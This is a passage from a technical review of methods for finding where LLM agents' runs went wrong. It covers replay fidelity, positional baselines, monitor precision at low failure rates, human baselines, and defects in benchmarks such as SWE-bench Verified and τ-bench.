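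Chance affects the scores on the runs that remain. With five continuations for the correction and five for the placebo, the score of 0.35 at step 2 of the refund run would have a standard error of about 0.24. An engineer who ran this test once could easily get a score of zero for a correction that works. Averaging over many runs helps, but Canale and Soulis estimate that it would take about 84 runs to reliably distinguish two models whose true scores are 10 points apart. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 runs a second time, its overall score changed by 3.5 points, but its scores on individual runs changed by 21 points on average.

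*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a game of hidden roles, includes an unaltered control replay in every experiment. The control is needed because the model behind the agents can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the least random setting.

### When the restored state is subtly wrong

Replay also assumes that the restored state matches the agent's original state. Two papers from November 2026 tested this and found that a restored state can pass sensible checks and still differ from the original.

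In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) made 284 attempts to replay 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps such as messaging, payments and music. Each attempt executed the recorded code again without letting a language model make new decisions. They accepted a replay if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original on two separate attempts.

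With the documented settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference arose because the simulation used random numbers to set the expiry times of login tokens, the strings of text that prove an agent has logged in. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed text and compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4, with one run unresolved.

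A mismatch in the printed text therefore seldom meant that the databases or test results were wrong. It still isn't safe to ignore the text, because a live agent would read the changed text and might act on it, whereas Liu and Lu were repeating fixed code.

Matching output can also hide differences in state. In the four remaining runs, the printed output and test results matched but the contents of the phone app's database did not. In another run, the two ways of restoring the state produced copies that matched on every check, although their random-number generators were at different positions. When Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to both copies, the replies matched but the stored data differed. The copies also held different login tokens. After the same logout instruction, an earlier token could still be used to add a playlist in one copy but no longer worked in the other.

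An engineer replaying the refund run could face a similar problem. Suppose the restored shop shows the right ticket and order, but the agent's login to the payment system has expired. Paying $50 would then fail, and the engineer might wrongly reject a correct diagnosis.

Liu and Lu did not measure how often this happens or estimate how hidden differences affect repair scores or the ranking of evaluators. Their study covers one agent in an old version of AppWorld. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they compared and when, and report the result of each check separately instead of just calling a run replayable. They also advise saving the state before grading it. In ten runs, exporting the databases after grading produced false mismatches, because grading had switched some of the export to a different database.

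In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found a problem with saved snapshots. In their tests, tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time, and a fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model. For each of 24 states, they restored the same snapshot five times and compared the restored copies with the continuation of the original run.

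The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshots did not record how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments in the copies. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

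Neither comparing the copies only with each other nor checking the final grades would have revealed this error. The grades never differed because the program retried failed tools until they worked. A language-model agent might instead change its plan when a tool fails, but nobody has yet measured how much difference that would make.

How much such an error matters depends on the claim. A researcher needs an exact replay to establish what would have happened in one run, but can estimate an average success rate as long as the restored runs succeed about as often as continuations of the original would. ReplayRCA's score is an average, and OpsWorld has no random tool failures, so this problem should not affect the score much.

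### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also propose a standard for any researcher who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The researcher should save a working state from the middle of the run, change only the relevant part of what the agent sees, and let the same agent continue. The researcher should also publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely restored runs match a live run when nothing has been changed.

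The proposal covers four ways to change the history. Each would test a different explanation of the refund agent's mistake:

| Change to the history | In the refund run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the old policy's text with the current one before step 5 | The agent paid $80 because of what it had read |
| Attribute the same text to another source | Present the old policy as something the customer pasted in | The agent trusts whatever its tools return |
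| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Fill the record with irrelevant but correct material | A long record alone causes mistakes |
| Insert an error | Add the old policy to a run that was going well | The old policy is enough to cause the overpayment |

The first test works because opening a document changes nothing in the shop. The same test would not make sense after the payment, because the agent's history would show a $50 refund while the bank had sent $80. An agent could never reach that situation by itself, so we would learn little about the original failure from its behaviour there.

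Few researchers work this way yet. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents classify 41 papers about agent failures. One classifier counted one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other counted three. The classifiers worked from short summaries, so the numbers are rough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found no measured replay certificate in the methods they examined that run such experiments. ReplayRCA meets part of the standard because its software verifies every observation before the chosen step, but its placebo reruns measure recovery, not agreement with the original run.

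The standard is still untested, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed an experiment that would apply it in full but have not run it. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to one such model with the same random seed, none of the new answers matched the originals. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 of its answers.

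### Actions that nobody can undo

Replay is hardest when an agent's actions can't be undone, which is also when mistakes matter most. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that restoring a saved state cannot retract an email the agent has already sent. Shah's method excludes real tools with side effects, and its demonstrations use mock tools.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for reversing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever reverses the action must have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The $80 refund fails at least two of these. The shop has no authority to take the money back from the customer's bank, and the customer may have noticed the payment or spent it.

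Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a list of 536 tools that agents can use and rated how reversible each one is. They put 115 in the least reversible class, which is 21.5% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that do more than read information. They drafted these ratings with AI help. When one of them reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the list.

Reversing an agent's action can destroy work that other people have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. If the shop restored its whole database to the moment before the refund, it would lose every order that customers had placed since.

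The practical alternative is to replay the run in a copy of the shop, with imitation payments and a simulated customer. The result depends on how closely the copy behaves like the real shop, and outside services are especially hard to copy. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's servers answered the agents' request the first time but rejected it during the replay because the servers had received too many requests.

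## What a fault-finding score has to beat

Replay is slow and often impossible, so most researchers still score fault-finders against an answer key. Such a score needs a baseline, but researchers use "baseline" to mean several things, and a fault-finder can beat one baseline while losing to another.

### What each baseline controls for

A random-guessing baseline accounts for the number of steps in each run. A random guess at the faulty step is right with probability 1/*n* in a run of *n* steps, and the baseline is the average of 1/*n* over all the runs. It can be high even when the average run has several steps. Naagarajan and Streif examined one set of 34 failed airline runs that averaged 5.5 steps, but a random guess would be right half the time because 14 of the runs had only one step.

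A content-blind rule, which picks a step by its position without using the run's content, also controls for where the labelled steps tend to fall. Similar rules work for other labels. In *LongRCA Bench*, an evaluator also has to name the role responsible for each failed run, such as the executor or the verifier. Always naming the most common role in each of the five sources of runs is right 40.3% of the time. The paper's own method scored 51.1%, but the five other methods in the comparison scored lower than this rule, between 19.0% and 27.5%.

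For an evaluator that only decides whether a run failed, the baseline is the share of runs that fail. Naagarajan and Streif had the language model Mistral-Small-24B judge 660 runs, of which 596 had failed. It called 640 of them failed, including all 64 successes, for an accuracy of about 87%. Calling every run failed would have given an accuracy of about 90%. This baseline does not help judge whether an evaluator can name the faulty step.

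A human baseline is the score of people who get the same record and a comparable amount of time. It controls for how hard the runs are to read and how ambiguous the answer key is. If experts name the labelled step 40% of the time, a program that scores 35% is doing quite well. But a human baseline is misleading on its own. If the labelled step is nearly always the last one, a rule that always answers "the last step" will beat most experts, and a comparison only with people would wrongly suggest that the rule is better than they are at finding faults.

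In papers that introduce a new method, "baseline" often means the best rival method. Jin and colleagues report gains of 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points over the strongest rival on the two parts of Who&When. Those parts contain 126 and 58 runs, so the gains come to about seven and five runs. Such a comparison can show progress, but it can't show that the new method has skill, because the rival may be no better than a positional rule.

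### When the last step is usually the answer

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often the decisive step of a failed run can be identified from its position alone. They ran airline and retail agents on τ-bench and labelled the decisive step of each failed run. In three sets of runs, most failures were omissions, in which the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. Always naming the last step was right 67% of the time for an airline agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, 88% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B, and 96% for a retail agent also built on Llama-3.1-8B.

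No method that read the runs did as well as the rule. One, which picked the step where the agent's internal activations were most unusual, scored 31%, 53% and 12% on the same three sets. Even Mistral-Small-24B's better scores on the airline runs, 31% and 85%, were below the rule's 67% and 88%.

The rule does well because the answer key marks each omission at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. GPT-4o tended to pick an early cause instead, choosing one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs by the larger airline agent. An engineer might find that early step more useful than the labelled one.

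Naagarajan and Streif used replay to find out how many failed runs have a decisive step that doesn't depend on this convention. At each point in a failed run, they checked whether the correct database changes could still produce the correct final database. If the changes could do so before a step but not after it, that step had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained such a step, including 56 of 154 on airline tasks and 10 of 442 on retail tasks. In the other 530, the goal was still reachable when the agent stopped.

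On 38 failed runs whose decisive step had been confirmed by replay, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, against 42.5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the rule's earlier success came from the labelling convention rather than from a tendency of agents to make their worst mistake last. But the test was weak and could easily have missed a moderate positional advantage. Random guessing scored so high because many of the runs were short, and the 95% confidence interval for the best rule runs from 29% to 61%.

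### Correcting a score for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the labelled steps, the length of each run and the evaluator's answers:

1. Score three rules against the answer key: always name the first step, always name the middle step and always name the last step. Calculate the score for random guessing as well.
2. Pick the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs, then measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this with many random halves and take the average.
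3. Subtract the best rule's accuracy from the evaluator's. The difference is the positional lift, L = Acc(*f*) − A<sub>pos</sub>, where *f* is the evaluator.
4. Test whether the lift could be luck. Resampling the runs gives a confidence interval, and a paired permutation test shows how often a lift that large would appear if the evaluator and the rule were equally good.
5. When testing several methods or datasets, demand stronger evidence from each, because about one useless method in 20 would pass an ordinary 5% test.

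Choosing the rule and scoring it on separate runs keeps a lucky fit from inflating its accuracy. Using the same runs for both raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

To illustrate the significance test, suppose an evaluator picks the labelled step in 45 of 100 failed refund runs, and a rule that always picks the last step is right in 38, a lift of 7 points. Both are right in 15 runs, only the evaluator in 30, and only the rule in 23. If neither were better, each would be equally likely to be the correct one in any of the 53 runs where just one is right, and the evaluator would be right in 30 or more of them about one time in five. The 45% is therefore poor evidence of skill, even though random guessing on six-step runs would score only 17%.

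A clearly positive lift shows that the evaluator used something other than the positions the rules use. But an evaluator that took the run into account can still have a lift of zero or less, especially where the rule already scores high. On the retail runs, the rule scores 96%, so even a perfect evaluator could gain only 4 points.

The lift also depends on which rules the score is compared with. Naagarajan and Streif tried a larger set of rules, including one for each fixed step number. On the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best of the three original rules. The best result in the original Who&When paper, about 25.4%, is below that 26.0%. On the Magentic-One runs, the best fixed choice was the ninth step, which raised the accuracy to beat from 10.4% to 13.4%. The correction should probably include these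 stronger rules, which take almost no computation.

### The spread across benchmarks

Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to 14 sets of runs, or splits, from five benchmarks. One benchmark, ProcessBench, consists of written solutions to maths problems in which the first wrong step is labelled.

| Split | Failed runs or solutions | Best positional rule | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama 8B | 110 | 96% | 31% |
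| τ-bench airline, Llama 8B | 34 | 88% | 50% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama 70B | 39 | 67% | 14% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma | 27 | 40% | 11% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen | 47 | 11% | 11% |
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 126 | 14% | 12% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 11% | 4% |
| TRAIL, research tasks | 113 | 13% | 6% |
| TRAIL, coding tasks | 30 | 0% | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 120 | 5% | about 1.5% |
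| ProcessBench, four maths sets | 2,221 | 16% to 23% | 14% to 21% |

An accuracy of 40% would be a large achievement on the TRAIL research tasks but none on the Gemma airline runs. The Qwen agent did the same airline tasks as the Llama agents, but the labelled steps in its failed runs were less concentrated at the end, because 15 of the 47 contained a harmful action instead of an omission.

The share of failed runs with a decisive step that replay can verify also varies widely. In a partly different collection of runs, it ranged from none of 30 for an airline agent built on Mistral to 87.4% of 199 for a GPT-4.1 agent handling telecom problems. Changing only the agent, only the type of task, or only the definition of a lost run can move the share by more than 30 points. For a coding agent, the share was 7.6% when a run counted as lost only if the known repair no longer made the tests pass,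 and 52.4% when it counted as lost as soon as the repair no longer fitted the files.

This makes it risky to compare fault-finding scores from different benchmarks, or even for different agents on one benchmark. If a developer switches to a new agent, an evaluator's accuracy might drop sharply because the new agent gives up less often. Naagarajan and Streif recommend publishing the verifiable share with each benchmark, along with the definition used to calculate it, which seems sensible.

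### Methods that still show skill

Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results on Who&When, and six clearly beat the positional rules. On the CaptainAgent runs, where always naming the first step scores 15.9% on the full set, a system called RAFFLES scored 51.6%, two versions of AgenTracer scored 42.9% and 37.3%, and CORRECT scored 38.1%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, where always naming the last step scores 12.1%, CHIEF scored 29.3% and RAFFLES 27.6%. AgenTracer and CORRECT did not clearly beat the rule there, and the best result in the original Who&When paper, 8.6%, was below it.

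The methods that they ran themselves did worse. Of 30 pairings of a method with a dataset, six passed the test after correction for multiple comparisons, and all six were language models finding the first wrong step in a maths solution. Qwen2.5-7B found it in 52% of the flawed solutions to one set of school maths problems, against 19% for the best rule. No method they tried on agents' runs passed. However, they used GPT-4o and fairly small open models, so these results are weak evidence of what stronger models can do.

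Later results are better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted twelve models to name the failing step. The best scores were 52.4% on the CaptainAgent runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the Magentic-One runs, from Opus 4.8. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how decisions and tool outputs depend on each other, beat AgenTracer by 8.7 points on the CaptainAgent runs and 5.2 points on the Magentic-One runs, which puts it at about 46% and 26%. All four scores are well above the stronger bars of 26.0% for CaptainAgent and 13.4% for Magentic-One.

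These tests can be very small. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so each Magentic-One run is worth 3.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 25.0% on the Magentic-One runs is seven correct answers, where the best fixed rule would be expected to get about four. On the CaptainAgent runs, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 22.2%, while a version 14 times larger scored 12.7%. The small model appears to beat the rule that always names the first step, but a rule that always names step 2 would score higher than the model.

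Other benchmarks may be less vulnerable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAVERSE, which contains 1,423 runs in coding, computer use and science. The first mistakes occur at many different step numbers, so Rahman and colleagues conclude that no fixed guess can succeed. That is plausible, but runs of different lengths can still go wrong at similar relative positions, so the rules are still worth scoring. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in 26.8% of the failed coding runs and 32.3% of the failed computer-use runs.

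### When failed runs are rare

The failure rate matters when judging a monitor that only flags runs as probably failed, but the position of the fault doesn't. Naagarajan and Streif built such a monitor, which combines how unusual the agent's internal activations are, how unusual its text is, and whether a tool returned an error. It learns what is usual from successful runs. When they set it to raise false alarms on 10% of successful runs, it caught 63.2% of failed ones.

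Precision, the share of alarms that are real, follows from these two rates and from the share of runs that fail, π:

precision = (0.632 × π) / (0.632 × π + 0.10 × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all runs that the monitor correctly flags. The denominator is that share plus the share it flags by mistake. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failed runs | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
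|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in the test data | 8,727 | 5,516 | 127 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 500 | 316 | 950 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 63 | 990 | 0.06 |

In every row, the monitor flags 63% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. Precision falls sharply because, when failures are rare, the false alarms far outnumber the failures it catches. Even the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every run in the test data would have given a precision of 0.87.

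If 1% of runs fail, catching every failure instead of 63% of them would raise precision only from 0.06 to 0.09. For half of the alarms to be real while the monitor still catches 63% of failures, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.6%. Naagarajan and Streif tested a stricter setting that caught 57.6% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 5% of successful ones. Its precision would be 0.38 if 5% of runs fail and 0.10 if 1% do.

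Accuracy is an even worse guide here. When 1% of runs fail, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, while this one is right about 90% of the time. This one is still useful because the runs it flags contain about six times as many failures as a random sample of the same size. An engineer at the refund shop could find 63 of the 100 failures by reading about 1,050 flagged runs instead of all 10,000. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people review first.

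Run length is another baseline for this task. A common measure of a monitor is how often it ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. On the 660 runs, a monitor using internal activations ranked the pair correctly 79% of the time, while counting steps alone was correct 72% of the time. After a statistical adjustment for transcript length, the activation monitor's score fell to 68%, so part of what it detects correlates with length.

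The same arithmetic applies to evaluators that flag individual steps. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked 17.4% of the segments in failed runs as errors, and 6.3% in successful runs. An evaluator that flagged every segment would have those same precisions. Errors also cluster. In the coding runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time if the step before it was wrong, and 3.0% of the time otherwise. An evaluator that had found one bad step could therefore flag the next without reading it and be right about 40% of the time.

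Benchmarks usually contain far more failed runs than a working agent would produce, because researchers collect failures deliberately. In TRAVERSE, about half of the coding runs and three-quarters of the computer-use runs failed. To predict how an evaluator will perform in use, readers can keep its recall and false alarm rate from the benchmark, but they need to recalculate its precision with their own agent's failure rate.

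### What a human baseline needs

None of these figures measures how well a person would do. Measuring that takes an experiment, and the result depends heavily on how the researchers set it up.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and external tools as the AI system they are compared with. For fault-finding, both need the same definition of the decisive step, because an evaluator who doesn't know how that definition treats omissions will lose points however well they read the run. Both also need access to the same inputs, tool results and websites. The display can affect people's scores too. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a program for viewing agents' runs, eight people answered 93% of questions about runs correctly, compared with 80% when they used another interface. If a program outscores people who had to scroll through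 a raw log, the difference may be due only to the log being hard to read.

The right participants depend on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of measuring general abilities. For fault-finding, such a sample would probably set a low bar, because many participants would never have seen a tool call. A company that wants to replace the engineers who read its failed runs needs to know how well those engineers do. Participants also need practice on runs that are not in the test. But if the practice includes feedback, they may learn that the answer is usually near the end of the run, so researchers should also compare participants' scores with those of the content-blind rules.

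A comparison between people and programs should set a realistic time limit for people, or several, and report the score at each. Giving both the same number of seconds would be pointless, since a language model can read a long run almost at once. The limit has to leave people time to read. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants had 15 minutes per task and spent about ten of them reading messages before they tried their first change.

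Paying participants a fixed fee per run rewards them for guessing quickly, which would make any program look good by comparison. Hourly pay with a bonus for correct answers is probably better, as long as participants don't learn the answers until the end.

Finally, the participants should not have written the answer key. If they had, their scores would partly measure agreement with themselves, and close colleagues who trained with the key's writers may share the same misunderstandings. A separate panel could write the key. No key would be needed if participants instead proposed corrections and researchers tested them by replay, with placebo reruns to account for lucky recoveries.

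Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers most of the details readers need. It calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time allowed, their results and any important differences from the AI's test. It also calls for developers who have no human baseline to explain why. Researchers who study fault-finding could use the same list with little change.

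### How well people have done so far

The labelling of *LongRCA Bench* provides the closest thing to a human baseline for naming the decisive step. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read runs that averaged 156 steps. In 310 cases where two of them independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The best automated method matched the final answer key in 24.1% of all runs. With stronger language models, it reached about 30% on a sample of 200.

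Agreement between two people gives only a rough idea of their accuracy. Suppose each run has one right answer and two people who are wrong rarely choose the same step. If all the runs were equally hard, each person would be right about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. If everyone got the easy runs right and the hard runs wrong, each person would be right about 40% of the time. The students' accuracy would then lie between 40% and 63%, which is better than the programs'. Unlike the programs, the students also saw how each run had been graded and had summaries to guide them.

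Rahman and colleagues report much closer agreement, with a kappa of 0.73 for the step of the first mistake. Their coding and computer-use runs were much shorter, averaging about 30 steps, and their definition of a mistake was more detailed. The step had to be a decision and not just a look at the environment, it had to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it had to take the task off every path that could still solve it. Both differences probably made the first mistake easier for people to identify. The models still found it in fewer than a third of the failed runs in both coding and computer use, which suggests the gap between people and those models was real.

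Studies of ordinary oversight give lower figures. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong, so always saying "correct" would have scored 50%. Participants could use the browser and had about five minutes per question. They were right 72.9% of the time with the standard display and 77.1% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

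The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for all of the new display's small advantage. The new display also made them more confident when they missed an error. With the old display, participants caught 54% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 8% of the right ones. If only 5% of answers were wrong, those rates would give a precision of about 0.25, the same as the monitor's. Two false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate, but human reviewers also lose precision when failures are rare.

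People who know that something went wrong can still miss where it started. In three trials of a cooking game in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants noticed an unexpected result but did not find the first error. The agent had kept going after its mistake, and they had expected it to correct itself. In three X-ray experiments described in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of those agents. That person had other work besides looking for errors, so these figures reflect normal practice more than human ability.

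None of these studies gave people and programs the same runs, information and question, and then scored both against a key written by other people. The 200-run sample from *LongRCA Bench* would be a good starting point for such a study. It contains about 32,000 steps, so one person spending a minute on each would need roughly 540 hours. That is a lot of reading, but the three experts who labelled MP-Bench for In and colleagues spent about 346 hours on it.

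## Faults in the task, the scoring or the automated judge

Every score for fault-finding assumes that the runs marked as failures really failed, and that something in the agent caused the failure. Suppose the refund agent makes sensible decisions throughout, but the test still records a failure. The test's author may have calculated the expected refund from the old policy. The payment system may have dropped the request without returning an error. The instructions may allow refunds for "delivery problems" without specifying whether a torn box counts. The simulated customer, a language model that plays the buyer, may have asked about the wrong order. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) shows a τ-bench retail run in which the simulated customer made up instructions in its first message.

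An engineer who assumes the agent is at fault will probably find a clumsy step in any of these runs, and may change something that worked.

### Where the agent ends

Whether a broken tool counts against the agent depends on what "the agent" includes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the language model and its harness together as the agent, as Anthropic does. But "harness" can also mean part of the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hosts the run, records it and handles the grading, and "scaffold" for the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model, which are part of the agent.

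Whether a fault counts as the agent's depends on who is evaluating it. If the shop's search tool lists the old policy first, the shop's owner should count this as a fault in the agent, because the owner runs the whole system and can fix the tool. A buyer choosing between two language models should not count it against either model, since both would get the same misleading list.

Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much the rest of the system matters. Their agents had to find and operate a published scientific model, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the information given to the agent, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. They tested 432 combinations on each of four tasks, in more than 18,000 runs.

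The information given to the agent affected scores more than time or model size did. That ranking partly reflects the ranges tested, since the information went from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task, while all three models came from the Qwen3.5 family. Still, a failure that seems to come from a weak model may come from a missing instruction. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so a single failed run is weak evidence about which part of the system to change.

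Asking the agent to verify its answer barely changed how much it verified, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed its behaviour substantially. The refund shop might likewise do better to build a tool that returns a policy's date than to add "check the date" to the prompt.

Ordinary software faults also cause agents to fail. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and code fixes from 40 agent software projects and sorted a sample of 385 into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and dependency drift (21.9%), where outside software that the agent relies on changes and is no longer compatible with it.

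Some of these faults would mislead anyone who reads the run. Shah and colleagues found that wrong time values typically came from faulty date conversions. If the shop's harness converted dates wrongly, the refund agent could check an outdated policy at step 4, see a recent date, and pay $80. Someone reading the record would think the agent had been careful and used a current policy.

These percentages are shares of the problems that developers reported and closed, or fixed in code, not shares of failed runs. Few people file a bug report because a model made a poor judgment. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted it to include failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

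### Tests that reject correct work

*RoadmapBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, separates failures of the model from four kinds of defect in the task. The instructions may omit a requirement, a test may be stricter than the instructions justify, the environment may lack necessary software, or the grading program may weight or group the tests wrongly.

The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious defects in 59.4% of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each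 of these problems.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

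OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not pick may contain more.

A flawed test can also reward an agent for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify, so an agent that had never seen the project could write a good fix and still fail. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the real project had added this parameter in a later version.

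OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. Investigator agents judged 200 of these broken, with a researcher making the final decision, while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 broken. Nobody gave the remaining 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests because its own models are scored on them, but anyone can check its published examples against the original code.

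### Customer service without a single right answer

The airline tasks in τ-bench have similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where the more capable agents did relatively worse. They asked language models whether each result deserved a pass, then checked the models' answers by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

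They then removed these tasks and recalculated pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. The average for 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Calculated from these two averages, pass^5 on the removed tasks was only about 1.6%, and removing any 25 tasks that agents fail this often would raise the average by a similar amount. The higher figure is fairer because the removed tasks had defects that were found by hand, but the rise itself is not evidence that they were defective.

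Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known issues in 24 of the same 50 tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a cleaned version that leaves out tasks with wrong passenger details in the answer key, requests for dates already past, or expected cancellations that the policy forbids.

According to *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers of the next version of the benchmark simulated each task and refined the instructions based on what happened. But this does not reveal every gap in the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, read the policies clause by clause and found 15 places in the airline policy where a competent agent could justify more than one action. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on one of these places.

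For example, the airline may offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents took this to mean that the customer must first change or cancel, so they withheld the compensation, but the answer key includes it. On the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models succeeded once in 24 attempts.

GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 64.5% of attempts at the others, while the gap for two weaker models was about 5 percentage points. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have had the smallest gap. The argument is reasonable, but GPT-5's 32.1% is nine successes in 28 attempts, so the size of its gap is very uncertain.

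Cao found two gaps in the retail policy. Neither affected a score, because the tools blocked the disputed actions. The airline tools leave more to the agent's judgment. A later revision, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven, but did not change the policy's wording. Two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule now have opposite expected answers.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked benchmarks' verdicts rather than their tasks. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official result in 92. These included correct runs that the benchmark had failed and incomplete runs that it had passed.

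| Audit | What it examined | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 often-failed problems out of 500 | 59.4% of those examined |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | About 30% of all tasks |
| Kirgis and colleagues, τ-bench airline | 50 tasks | 50% |
| Cao, τ²-bench airline | 50 tasks, for policy gaps only | 14% |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues, four benchmark families | 496 verdicts | 18.5% of verdicts wrong |

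These rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. But they are high enough that anyone looking for a decisive step should first confirm that the task was sound.

### Sorting agent limits from task defects

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang label coding agents' failures by whether they result from the agent's own limits or from a defect in the task. Task defects include ambiguous specifications, broken environments and tests whose results vary between runs. On one software engineering benchmark, human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.929. In a second version of the paper, kappa was above 0.84 for 158 cases across two benchmarks, whose rates of task defects differed considerably.

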